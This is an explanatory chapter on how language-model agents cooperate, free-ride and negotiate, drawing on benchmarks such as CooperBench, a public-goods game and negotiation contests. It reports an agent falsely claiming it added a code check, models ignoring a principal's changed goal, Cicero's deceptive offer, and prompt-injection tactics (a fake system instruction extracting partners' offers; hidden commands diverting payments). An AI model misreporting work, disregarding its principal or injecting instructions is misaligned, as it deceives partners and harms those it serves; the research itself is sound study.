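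The messages came from a search for versions that would spread, so the experiments do not show how often this happens by accident. Agents with no task or defined role were more susceptible, and a short warning in the instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk "real but currently limited".

### Firmness and openness

An agent that ignored every message after its first instructions would do very well on most of these tests, but it would be a poor member of the workshop because it could not accept a new deadline from its owner or agree with B to take turns. An agent that agreed to every request would be just as unreliable, because whoever wrote to it last could control it.

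To test directly whether an agent is open to a new goal, Menon and colleagues changed its original instructions halfway through, from making a profit to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude switched well when it used extended reasoning. Keeping the old goal in this test meant disobeying the principal, but the models may have failed to notice the change rather than deliberately ignored it.

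Openness also lets agents correct one another. Vaid's warnings worked only because agents listened to their teammates. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a warned agent sometimes persuaded another agent to abandon the cause it was spreading.

In 1995, Castelfranchi proposed a "double filter" that would let an agent listen to others without losing control of itself. Under the first filter, the agent believes new information only if it is relevant and credible, so promises and threats can't change its beliefs. Another agent can pay it to load a van, for example, but not to believe that the van is empty. Under the second filter, the agent adopts another's goal only if doing so serves a goal it already has.

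The filter on beliefs would not have stopped cheating from spreading, because the record was accurate and the system had accepted the code. An agent would have had to ask whether getting its own code accepted the same way served its principal. The filter on goals therefore works only if the agent understands what its principal wants.

The agent also has to consider who is asking. Suppose A receives a message that its order can wait until Monday. If the message comes from A's owner, A should change its plans. If it comes from B, who wants the machine on Friday, A should check with its owner and keep working in the meantime. A tester could send the same message from each of them to detect both agents that always give way and agents that never do.

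## Collaboration, competition and exploitation

A can load the van for B without the two of them working together. Drivers in ordinary traffic also adjust to one another, but Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, do not count this as teamwork. They do count a convoy, whose drivers have decided to travel somewhere together and act differently from ordinary drivers when something goes wrong.

### The duty to tell partners

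Levesque and colleagues use a convoy of two cars to show why it isn't enough for each driver to intend to do their own part. One driver is leading the other home, and both know that each will continue as long as the other does. If the leader realises that they don't know the way, they have to give up their goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops them from speeding off. If the follower recognises a street and can get home alone, they can pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even two considerate drivers can lose each other, because each may wrongly think that the other has left the convoy for a reason like these. For example, if the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way and drive on.

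Levesque and colleagues' remedy is the joint persistent goal. Agents x and y have such a goal that p, relative to a reason q, if they mutually believe that p is false and that both want it to become true. They must also mutually believe that each has at least a "weak goal" that p, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds. Agent x has a weak goal that p in any of these cases:

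- x does not believe that p is true and wants it to become true;
- x believes that p is true and wants this to be mutually believed;
- x believes that p can never be true and wants this to be mutually believed.

An agent that privately discovers that the goal has been achieved or is impossible therefore stops pursuing it, but takes on the goal of letting its partner know. Course slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone give a later version of the definition, which extends this duty to an agent that believes the goal has become irrelevant.

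Suppose A, B and C have a joint goal of getting the machine running by Thursday. The table shows what could go wrong if one of them kept quiet.

| What one member learns | What happens if it tells nobody |
|---|---|
| C gets the machine running a day early | A pays to hire another machine for Thursday |
| C finds a cracked frame that will take two weeks to replace | A spends a day looking for a bearing, and B turns down a hired machine |
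| A hears that both customers have cancelled | C works through the night on the repair |

If C had only an individual goal, it could drop that goal and go home once it found the crack. Because the goal is joint, C must tell the others first.

The joint goal also requires A to keep working if it only suspects that C has given up. This may waste some effort, but A can rely on C to tell it if the work is futile. If each member quit at the first doubt, the project would collapse. Levesque and colleagues compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both refuse than if they both cooperate. A lost message could leave an agent bound to the goal forever, so the agents can include an expiry date in q.

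The definition is demanding because it requires mutual belief. If C suspects that A doesn't really share the goal, there is no joint commitment, even if A thinks there is. A tester can at least check the message log to see whether C reported the cracked frame and how soon.

### Shared plans

A joint goal leaves open who does what. In Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, a group's plan, or SharedPlan, has three main parts:

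- a recipe for the action, possibly incomplete, that the members mutually believe will work;
- each member's intention that the whole action succeed and that the others succeed in their parts;
- individual or shared plans for the parts.

In their example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. They don't need to know each other's recipes, but both need to know how they will make the dessert, and they can't use the same pan at the same time. Because Kate also intends Dan's lasagne to succeed, she has a reason to tell him when she will need the pan.

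Some teams share much less. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge's *A Tuning Machine for Cooperative Problem Solving* contrasts researchers who plan a proof together with spies who each know only their own task and may not know the main goal or who else is involved. It defines five types of collective commitment to cover such differences. A test of collaboration should therefore state how much the members are supposed to share, since a spy should not keep the whole group informed.

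*Towards Flexible Teamwork* presents STEAM, a working program that combines joint intentions with ideas from SharedPlans and uses its commitments to decide when to communicate. Grosz and Kraus argue that the ability to collaborate "cannot be patched on, but must be designed in from the start". Language models, by contrast, learn mostly from text and from training as assistants to one user, so how well they collaborate with one another is an open question.

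### Tests with a shared goal

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each saw about half the squares and had to agree on every move, but could communicate in any format. For comparison, a single agent received both half-maps. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, and the drop was especially large for distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. In one failure, one copy of Grok 3 gave coordinates as row and column, and the other read them as column and row.

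How a conversation began made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When the weaker model started, o3 partly copied its vague style. A single opening message from o3 setting out a coordinate system considerably improved the results of two weaker agents, which then finished the maze without o3. The weaker models could evidently follow a good shared convention but often failed to establish one.

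An agent that names only its preferred move doesn't tell its partner how sure it is. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified task, agents exchanging only their preferred actions can keep repeating the first speaker's choice. In one three-round example, that choice differs a quarter of the time from the best choice given the agents' combined knowledge. Exchanging exact probabilities avoids the problem. On the maze task, the probabilities that language models stated were often no more useful than naming a move. They became more useful after they were calibrated, so that moves given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time.

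Consulting a partner less often can be reasonable. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person each controlled one figure in a shared maze, and the team had to reach a target in as few turns as possible. Models that were good at solving mazes alone involved the person in about 80% of first decisions when the person's route was shorter, and almost never when the person had no advantage. Command R, the weakest model, made no such distinction.

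*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two coding agents each add a different feature to the same program. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other. A pair succeeds if its merged code passes the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent given both features to add.

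The agents spent up to 20% of their steps communicating. This reduced conflicting edits but did not make pairs more successful, because agents often agreed on where each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines of a file but never discussed which values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent knew what its partner was doing but acted as though it didn't. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26%, the main problem was communication, such as an unanswered question. One agent promised to add a check to the code and then reported that it had done so, but the check was missing after the merge. The duty to tell partners that a goal is achieved only helps if the report is true, and here the partner couldn't verify the report because it couldn't see the other agent's copy of the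 code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents include pieces of their code in messages so that partners can verify such claims.

The gap was much smaller by May 2026, when the CooperBench team (2026) tested GPT-5.5. Pairs that could share code through Git, a system for tracking changes to programs, passed 51% of tasks, compared with 56% for a single agent. Teams with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad passed 61%. The remaining problem was mostly combining the agents' work. In 72% of the failures by pairs using Git, the tests could not run on the merged code. In 32% of all pairs using Git, including those that passed, both agents ended up with the same code, which often meant that they had copied each other and lost one of the features.

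In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents turn recurring problems into rules that the surrounding software then enforced. On 47 of the tasks, pairs under such rules succeeded 28 times and a single agent using the same model succeeded 26 times, a difference too small to show that pairs are better. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) reports that most gains reported for recent coordination designs are no larger than the variation it measured between runs on a customer-service benchmark. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, so earlier scores on the full set may understate what both pairs and single agents can do.

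In Khatua and colleagues' small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by teams of simulated robots, found a smaller decline, from 48.8% to 45.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were fairly stable across team sizes, while weaker open models declined more sharply. The drop in success from adding an agent therefore seems to depend a good deal on the model and the task.

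### When interests partly conflict

No agent in these tests gains by letting its partner down. In the workshop, however, a member can gain by leaving the machine's maintenance to the others. Suppose a member who does a share of the maintenance loses 4 points, and each share gives all three members 2 points. If n members contribute, each contributor nets 2n − 4 points and each free rider, who doesn't contribute, nets 2n.

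| Members who contribute | Each contributor nets | Each free rider nets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | – | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, a member that stops contributing saves 4 points and loses 2. But if all three stop, each gets 0 instead of 2. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off. The dilemma arises only if a share requires between 2 and 6 points. Below 2, each member would gain by contributing even if nobody else did, and above 6, the group would be better off without the maintenance. The licence that needs all three signatures does not create this dilemma.

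Competition does not have to involve exploitation. If A wins an order by bidding less than B, B loses the order, but A has not taken advantage of any help from B. Exploitation means gaining from a partner's cooperation at the partner's expense. If B and C maintain the machine and A doesn't, A gets 4 points and B and C each get 0, whereas each would get 2 if all three contributed. Compared with no maintenance at all, B and C have lost nothing, so a tester has to choose the comparison in advance. A might also have forgotten its turn, so one missed share is weak evidence of its intentions.

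An agent's exploitability is how much the worst possible partners can take from it. One way to measure this is to subtract the agent's payoff with those partners from the payoff it could guarantee itself. In the workshop, an agent can guarantee itself 0 by never contributing. The table shows an agent's total over ten rounds under each of three rules. Under the conditional rule, an agent contributes in the first round and afterwards only if both others contributed in the previous round.

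| Agent's rule | Both partners always contribute | Both partners use the conditional rule | Both partners never contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| Never contribute | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Conditional | 20 | 20 | −2 |

Over ten rounds, exploitability is 20 points for the agent that always contributes, 0 for the agent that never contributes and 2 for the conditional agent. Never contributing is the safest policy, but it does badly with conditional partners and exploits those who always contribute. The conditional agent is almost as safe, and it cooperates fully with anyone willing to do the same.

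### Repeated play and reputation

Repeated interaction can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish agent. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability d, and A's partners contribute until someone free-rides, then stop for good. If A always contributes, it can expect 2/(1 − d) points in total. If it free-rides in the first round, it gets 4 points and then nothing. Always contributing is at least as good if d is 0.5 or more.

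This reasoning fails if everyone knows which round is the last, because nobody can punish free riding in that round. If all the agents expect free riding in the last round, they have no reason to contribute in the one before, and so on back to the first.

Reputation extends the effect to partners who have not yet met the agent. If B tells C that A skips maintenance, C may leave A's repairs until last. This can deter A only if C recognises A and has reliable information about it. Agents that start each session without memory would need a shared record.

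*The Memory Curse* (2026), however, reports that longer recall erodes cooperative intent in language-model agents. One of its four games has the same proportions as the workshop example. Three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. Remembering past rounds helps agents reward cooperation, but it can also keep reminding them of an old defection.

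### Tests with mixed motives

Melting Pot, an earlier benchmark, placed agents that learn by trial and reward in mixed-motive situations and tested them with unfamiliar partners. The Concordia Contest of 2024 applied this approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of language-model agents shared resources such as a fishery, and most groups used them up.

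Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all using Google's small Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. The agents faced five kinds of situation, including haggling over fruit, forming an alliance between two villages and deciding whether to strike for higher wages. In the strike, all workers gain if enough of them stop work, but each is tempted to keep earning. In some runs, copies of the tested agent were the majority, which showed whether they kept cooperating with each other despite a few uncooperative strangers. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the rest of the group.

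On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents averaged 0.426 in situations they had not seen before, and only five clearly beat a baseline "rational agent". The best agents differed from this baseline most in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. But several teams reported much higher scores during development, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice situations. The model also sometimes produced meaningless output. The contest is therefore better evidence of which social skills are difficult than of how well current models perform.

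Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five newer models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and, in each of ten rounds, can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys all savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so meeting the target leaves the group better off on average only if p is above 0.5.

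When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed at zero risk, when contributing benefited nobody. Huynh and colleagues then replaced phrases that urged cooperation, such as the statement that the group "must" reach the target, with neutral wording. This alone made little difference at zero risk. In a further version, they kept the neutral wording and told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average total contribution per player.

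| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, told to maximise own payoff | 10% risk, same instruction | 90% risk, same instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna, when told to consider just its own payoff, contributed little when the risk was low and an equal share when it was high. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but caution cannot explain paying when there is no risk.

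Mixed groups revealed weaknesses that did not appear in games between copies of the same model. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round. Some models also took advantage of others' generosity. In a group with five copies of Grok 4.20, which gave far more than their share, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units.

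### Poor ability or unwillingness

Poor ability best explains the failures in the mazes and in CooperBench. An agent gained nothing by promising a check and leaving it out, because its own feature counted only if the merged code passed both sets of tests. The models also did better after a good opening message, which suggests that they lacked a method for cooperating rather than a motive.

Huynh and colleagues' game is harder to interpret. In separate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid more at a given risk, but they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. In this they resembled the models that predicted an opponent's moves at rock-paper-scissors but did not exploit them. At zero risk, adding one sentence about the goal to the neutral wording cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution from 18.0 units to 0.3. It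 could therefore respond to its payoff, but it seems to have contributed an equal share by default.

This default can look like goodwill or selfishness. Qwen3-235B withheld its last-round contribution about as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so it was probably responding to the round number rather than calculating how to exploit the others. Grok 4.20 contributed almost everything even when told that only its own payoff mattered. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of its later contributions, but at zero risk contributing was pointless whatever the total.

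More capable agents may be less willing to cooperate. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reasoning models free-ride more in public-goods games. To tell whether a group fails because its agents are unwilling to cooperate or because they coordinate poorly, a tester could first give them a version of the task in which their interests fully agree. If they succeed at that version but fail when agents can gain by free riding, poor coordination is an unlikely cause.

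People can also end up with unwilling agents because of how they choose them. Within a single game, whoever contributes less can expect to earn more than the others, whether or not the group reaches its target. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copied those that earned more. With only six agents, copying favoured Qwen3-235B. At a 90% risk, these groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. If the owners in the workshop kept replacing their agents with copies of that month's highest earner, one free rider would be enough to leave them with three agents that never maintain the machine.

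## Negotiation

In the maintenance game, each member can only contribute or hold back. If A and B can also propose terms and promise to keep them, they can, for example, agree on a rota or swap time on the machine for time with the van. Negotiation is how parties settle such terms when their interests partly conflict.

### Dividing value and creating it

Each party comes to a negotiation with preferences over the possible outcomes and a disagreement point, which is what it gets if the talks fail. The parties then make offers. A party concedes when it makes an offer worse for itself than its last. The talks end when one side accepts an offer or walks away, or when time runs out.

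Suppose A and B are negotiating over who uses the machine and the van next week. The table shows how many points a full week with each item is worth to A and to B. Part of a week is worth a proportional number of points.

| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 70 | 30 |
| Van | 30 | 70 |

If A and B were dividing only the machine, every extra hour for A would be an hour less for B. Negotiation researchers call this distributive bargaining. With two things to divide, they can also create value. Splitting both evenly gives each of them 50 points (for A, 35 from the machine and 15 from the van), but if A takes the machine all week and B takes the van, each gets 70. Researchers call bargaining that allows such gains integrative, and they call trading concessions on different issues logrolling.

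No other division gives the two a higher total than 140 points. From there, A can gain only if B loses more. If A took one working day with the van from B, A would gain 6 points and B would lose 14.

To find the trade, A has to learn or infer that B cares more about the van. Both could state what they want, but revealing too much can weaken their bargaining positions. If B learns that A would accept anything above 40 points, B has little reason to offer 70. A can limit this risk by revealing which item it prefers but not the lowest result it would accept.

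### The Nash bargaining solution

Many divisions are better for both agents than an even split. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among them. If an agreement gives A and B the payoffs u_A and u_B, and their disagreement payoffs are d_A and d_B, the Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B),

provided that neither side gets less than its disagreement payoff. Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

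- no other possible agreement is better for one side without being worse for the other;
- parties in identical positions get the same;
- the scale on which each side measures its points makes no difference;
- removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the result.

Suppose A can rent a machine elsewhere if the talks fail, which is worth 40 points, while B's best alternative is worth 20. An even split then has a product of 10 × 30 = 300, the trade has 30 × 50 = 1,500, and the trade with an extra day of the van for A has 36 × 36 = 1,296. The trade has the highest product of all, so A gets no more than B despite its better alternative.

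If A finds a better rental, worth 60 points, the trade's product falls to 10 × 50 = 500. The highest product, about 576, now comes from giving A the machine plus 19% of the van's week, or roughly one day. A then gets about 75.7 points and B about 56.7. Having the rental as an option improves A's terms even though A never uses it, but only if it is worth more than about 48.6 points, because van time is worth much more to B than to A.

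### Alternating offers and concessions

Nash's solution picks out an agreement but leaves open how the parties might reach it. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model has them take turns making offers, with delay as the source of pressure. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points, and each round of delay reduces the value of any agreement to both of them by 10%. Call the amount that a proposer can secure x. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and can then secure x, which is worth only 0.9x now. The proposer therefore has to offer 0.9x and keeps the rest:

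x = 100 − 0.9x, so x is about 52.6.

The responder accepts the other 47.4 at once, since waiting would bring nothing better. If each round of delay leaves B with only 40% of the value while A still keeps 90%, A can secure 93.75 points by making the first offer. Patience therefore gives a negotiator bargaining power, much as a good alternative does.

Real negotiators rarely know how patient the other side is. A common approach in negotiating programs is to lower the demand as a deadline approaches. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings described a family of such concession strategies in 1998. In a simple version, an agent's demand in round t of T is

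start − (start − limit) × (t/T)^e.

The table shows A's demands if it starts at 90 points, has a limit of 40 and faces a deadline of ten rounds.

| Strategy | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold firm until late (e = 5) | 88.4 | 60.5 | 40 |
| Concede steadily (e = 1) | 65 | 45 | 40 |
| Concede early (e = 0.2) | 46.5 | 41.0 | 40 |

An agent that holds firm does well against one that concedes early, but two firm agents will waste most of the available time and may never agree.

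A negotiator that demands a number of points must also choose a package that provides them. A can get 70 points by taking the machine all week, which leaves B with 70. A can also get 70 from the van and four sevenths of the machine's time, which leaves B with about 13. A good negotiator looks for the package that is best for the other side among those that are equally good for itself.

### Agreement without offers

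Much everyday bargaining involves no offers. If A and B both arrive at the machine at eight, and both know that A's customer is coming at ten and B's is coming tomorrow, B may let A go first without discussing it. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, calls this virtual bargaining. Each party imagines the deal they would reach if they talked, and then does their part.

Chater describes an experiment in which one player, the sender, sees what is inside three boxes and places a single token on one of them. The other player, the receiver, then decides which boxes to open. Bananas win points for both players and scorpions lose them points. When both know that there is one banana, the sender marks the banana. When both know that there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically switch to marking the scorpion, and receivers open the two unmarked boxes. The players never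 discuss this, and they play with a new stranger on every trial. Marking the scorpion is the convention they would have chosen if they had discussed it, since it wins two bananas.

The method depends on what the players know in common. Senders mark the scorpion much less often when they know that the receiver has not been told how many bananas there are. In the workshop, if B's deadline has moved to ten this morning and A doesn't know, each will expect the other to give way.

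Virtual bargaining is harder when interests conflict, as Chater acknowledges. If both customers are coming at ten, A and B may each imagine a deal that favours themselves. Talking does not always solve this. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile sale unless it forces someone to take part or an outsider pays a subsidy. Some negotiations can therefore fail even when both sides are skilled.

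### Contests between negotiating agents

Researchers have long compared concession strategies by having programs negotiate against each other. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which began in 2010, did this with hand-coded strategies.

In 2022, Meta's program Cicero used ordinary language to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Cicero combined a language model with a planner that predicted the other players' moves. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Its developers had tried to make it largely honest, but other researchers later pointed to a game in which it offered to protect a player it had already agreed to help attack.

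Cicero needed special training for a single game, whereas entrants in a February 2025 competition only had to write instructions for a general language model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) analysed 180,098 negotiations between 451 agents, using instructions written by 278 people in more than 40 countries. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair sale was purely distributive, meaning that one side's gain was the other's loss. The two contracts allowed logrolling, in which each side concedes on issues it values less in return for gains on those it values more.

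GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side) and for dominance (firmness and pushing for one's own interests). An agent could score highly on both. The table shows what each trait predicted.

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Less often |
| Own result, counting failed talks | More points in the contracts and better prices | Better prices, but no clear effect on points |
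| Own result when they reached a deal | Fewer points in the contracts | More points and better prices |
| Other side's satisfaction | Higher | No clear effect |

Warm agents therefore did well by keeping the talks going, not by getting better terms. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its talks and gains 10 points each time, while a tough one closes 60% and gains 13. The warm agent averages 9 points per negotiation and the tough one 7.8. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal" that was told to use ruthless tactics. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible, and it did well at both.

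The entrants wrote their own prompts, so those who wrote warm ones may also have written better ones in other ways. The benefit of warmth probably depends on the other side's alternatives. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, notes in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that someone with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when treated coldly. A tough approach can also work if a refusal does not end the talks. In a multiplayer bargaining experiment reported in Qian, Zhu and colleagues' *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (2026), programs using Bayes' rule gained the most by making aggressive proposals, even though the other players often rejected them.

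Some entrants in the 2025 competition used methods that would hardly work on people. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its partner what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and said that it would not be able to see the answer. Many partners complied, and the agent became one of the best at claiming value. The overall winner, NegoMate, instead prepared for each of its nearly 400 negotiations by working through its goals, its priorities and the point at which it would walk away.

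### How rationally language models bargain

A contest ranks negotiators, but all of them may have missed a better deal. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, therefore used problems with a known best answer. In one, two agents divide 100 units of each of two goods. One agent values the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent has the opposite preferences. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, they score the maximum of 400 points together. Splitting both goods evenly gives them 300, or 75% of the maximum.

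The researchers tested two small models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. When the models talked freely until they agreed, their deals averaged 75.3% and 76.1% of the maximum value, about what an even split would give. When they had to use fixed message types for offers and acceptances, the averages were 75.8% and 83.5%. Llama 4 Scout evidently benefited from the structure, but both models still left a good deal of value unclaimed.

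Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do. When the item was worth 90, Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once. The right bidder won every time with both models, so checking only the winner would not have revealed this difference.

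These models are much weaker than current ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides broader evidence from 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low. Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing its own, given what it knows.

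In the main experiment, the models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. When Liang and Xu counted the assigned cost of delay, the models lost about a third of the possible value. This loss is partly artificial because a round between two programs takes seconds, but it would matter if a person had to approve every offer.

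Weak models also agreed to contracts on which one side lost money. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between models in the lowest tier, 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier. The agents were instructed to reject such contracts, and only had to compare a profit with zero to do so. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), by contrast, found a high rate even on average across models, with agents accepting deals that left them worse off 15.1% of the time. It also reports that agents often passed over a better proposal before settling on the final one, and that a simple concession rule outperformed them. The rule has the advantage of comparing every offer with a definite limit.

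### What stronger models gain

People who delegate a negotiation to an agent also need to know how much the choice of model matters. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents bargained for them without further human input. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

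Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one version, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

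People represented by the weaker agent hardly noticed. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, whereas instructions had a considerable effect in the competition. The difference may be because the employees were trading cheap items with colleagues and few of them wrote detailed strategies.

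Liang and Xu found that the stronger model had an advantage within OpenAI's range, similar to the one between Anthropic's models. Replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as buyer cut the buyer's share of the profit from 37.9% to 35.2%. Between models from different companies, strength was a poor guide to the share each would get. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max helped to create nearly as much joint profit as the other top models, but as a seller against them it kept only 27%. Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and took 67% as a buyer.

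The owner's instructions to the agent had an even larger effect. Each prompt stated how much each side would lose from delay, and these figures accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. An owner in a hurry could therefore tell its agent to bargain as if it could wait. But the prompts in the experiment gave each agent the other's figure, whereas a real opponent would have reason to doubt a claim of patience.

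In a larger market, an agent also has to decide whom to bargain with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses. A customer gained only if the order included everything requested, and gained more at a lower price. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when a perfect search supplied the three best matches, but results were worse with an ordinary search.

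Giving the agents more choice made the results even worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see. They also chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. An agent that accepts the first proposal gives up a source of bargaining power, because a rival's offer could have become its disagreement point.

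Stronger models generally resisted manipulation better. Fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands in a business's description had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all payments to the dishonest business. All these models are now old, so the experiment is more useful as a guide to what to test than as a prediction of how today's agents would shop.

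### What a good score means

A high score in one of these tests can mean several things. In the workshop, with disagreement payoffs of 40 for A and 20 for B, the possible agreements include these:

| Agreement | A gets | B gets | Total | Gains over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both evenly | 50 | 50 | 100 | 10 and 30 |
| A has the machine, B the van | 70 | 70 | 140 | 30 and 50 |
| The same, but A has the van for one day | 76 | 56 | 132 | 36 and 36 |
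| The same, but A has the van for three days | 88 | 28 | 116 | 48 and 8 |

If the score is A's own gain, the last agreement is the best of the four. The trade has the highest total and is fair in the sense that both parties get the same number of points. Someone who thinks both should gain equally from the deal, however, would give A the van for a day and accept a lower total. An even split looks fair but has the lowest total of the four. A tester who wants to score fairness therefore has to decide what should be equal between the parties.

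An agent's own gain also depends on its opponent and its role. When Liang and Xu had models bargain with copies of themselves, buyers took on average 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's models were also the sellers left with 30%, so the result doesn't show that they bargain better. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) has every model play every other in both roles, which helps to separate skill from a tendency to favour buyers or sellers. It also keeps binding offers separate from conversation, so a tester can calculate each side's result without interpreting what the agents meant.

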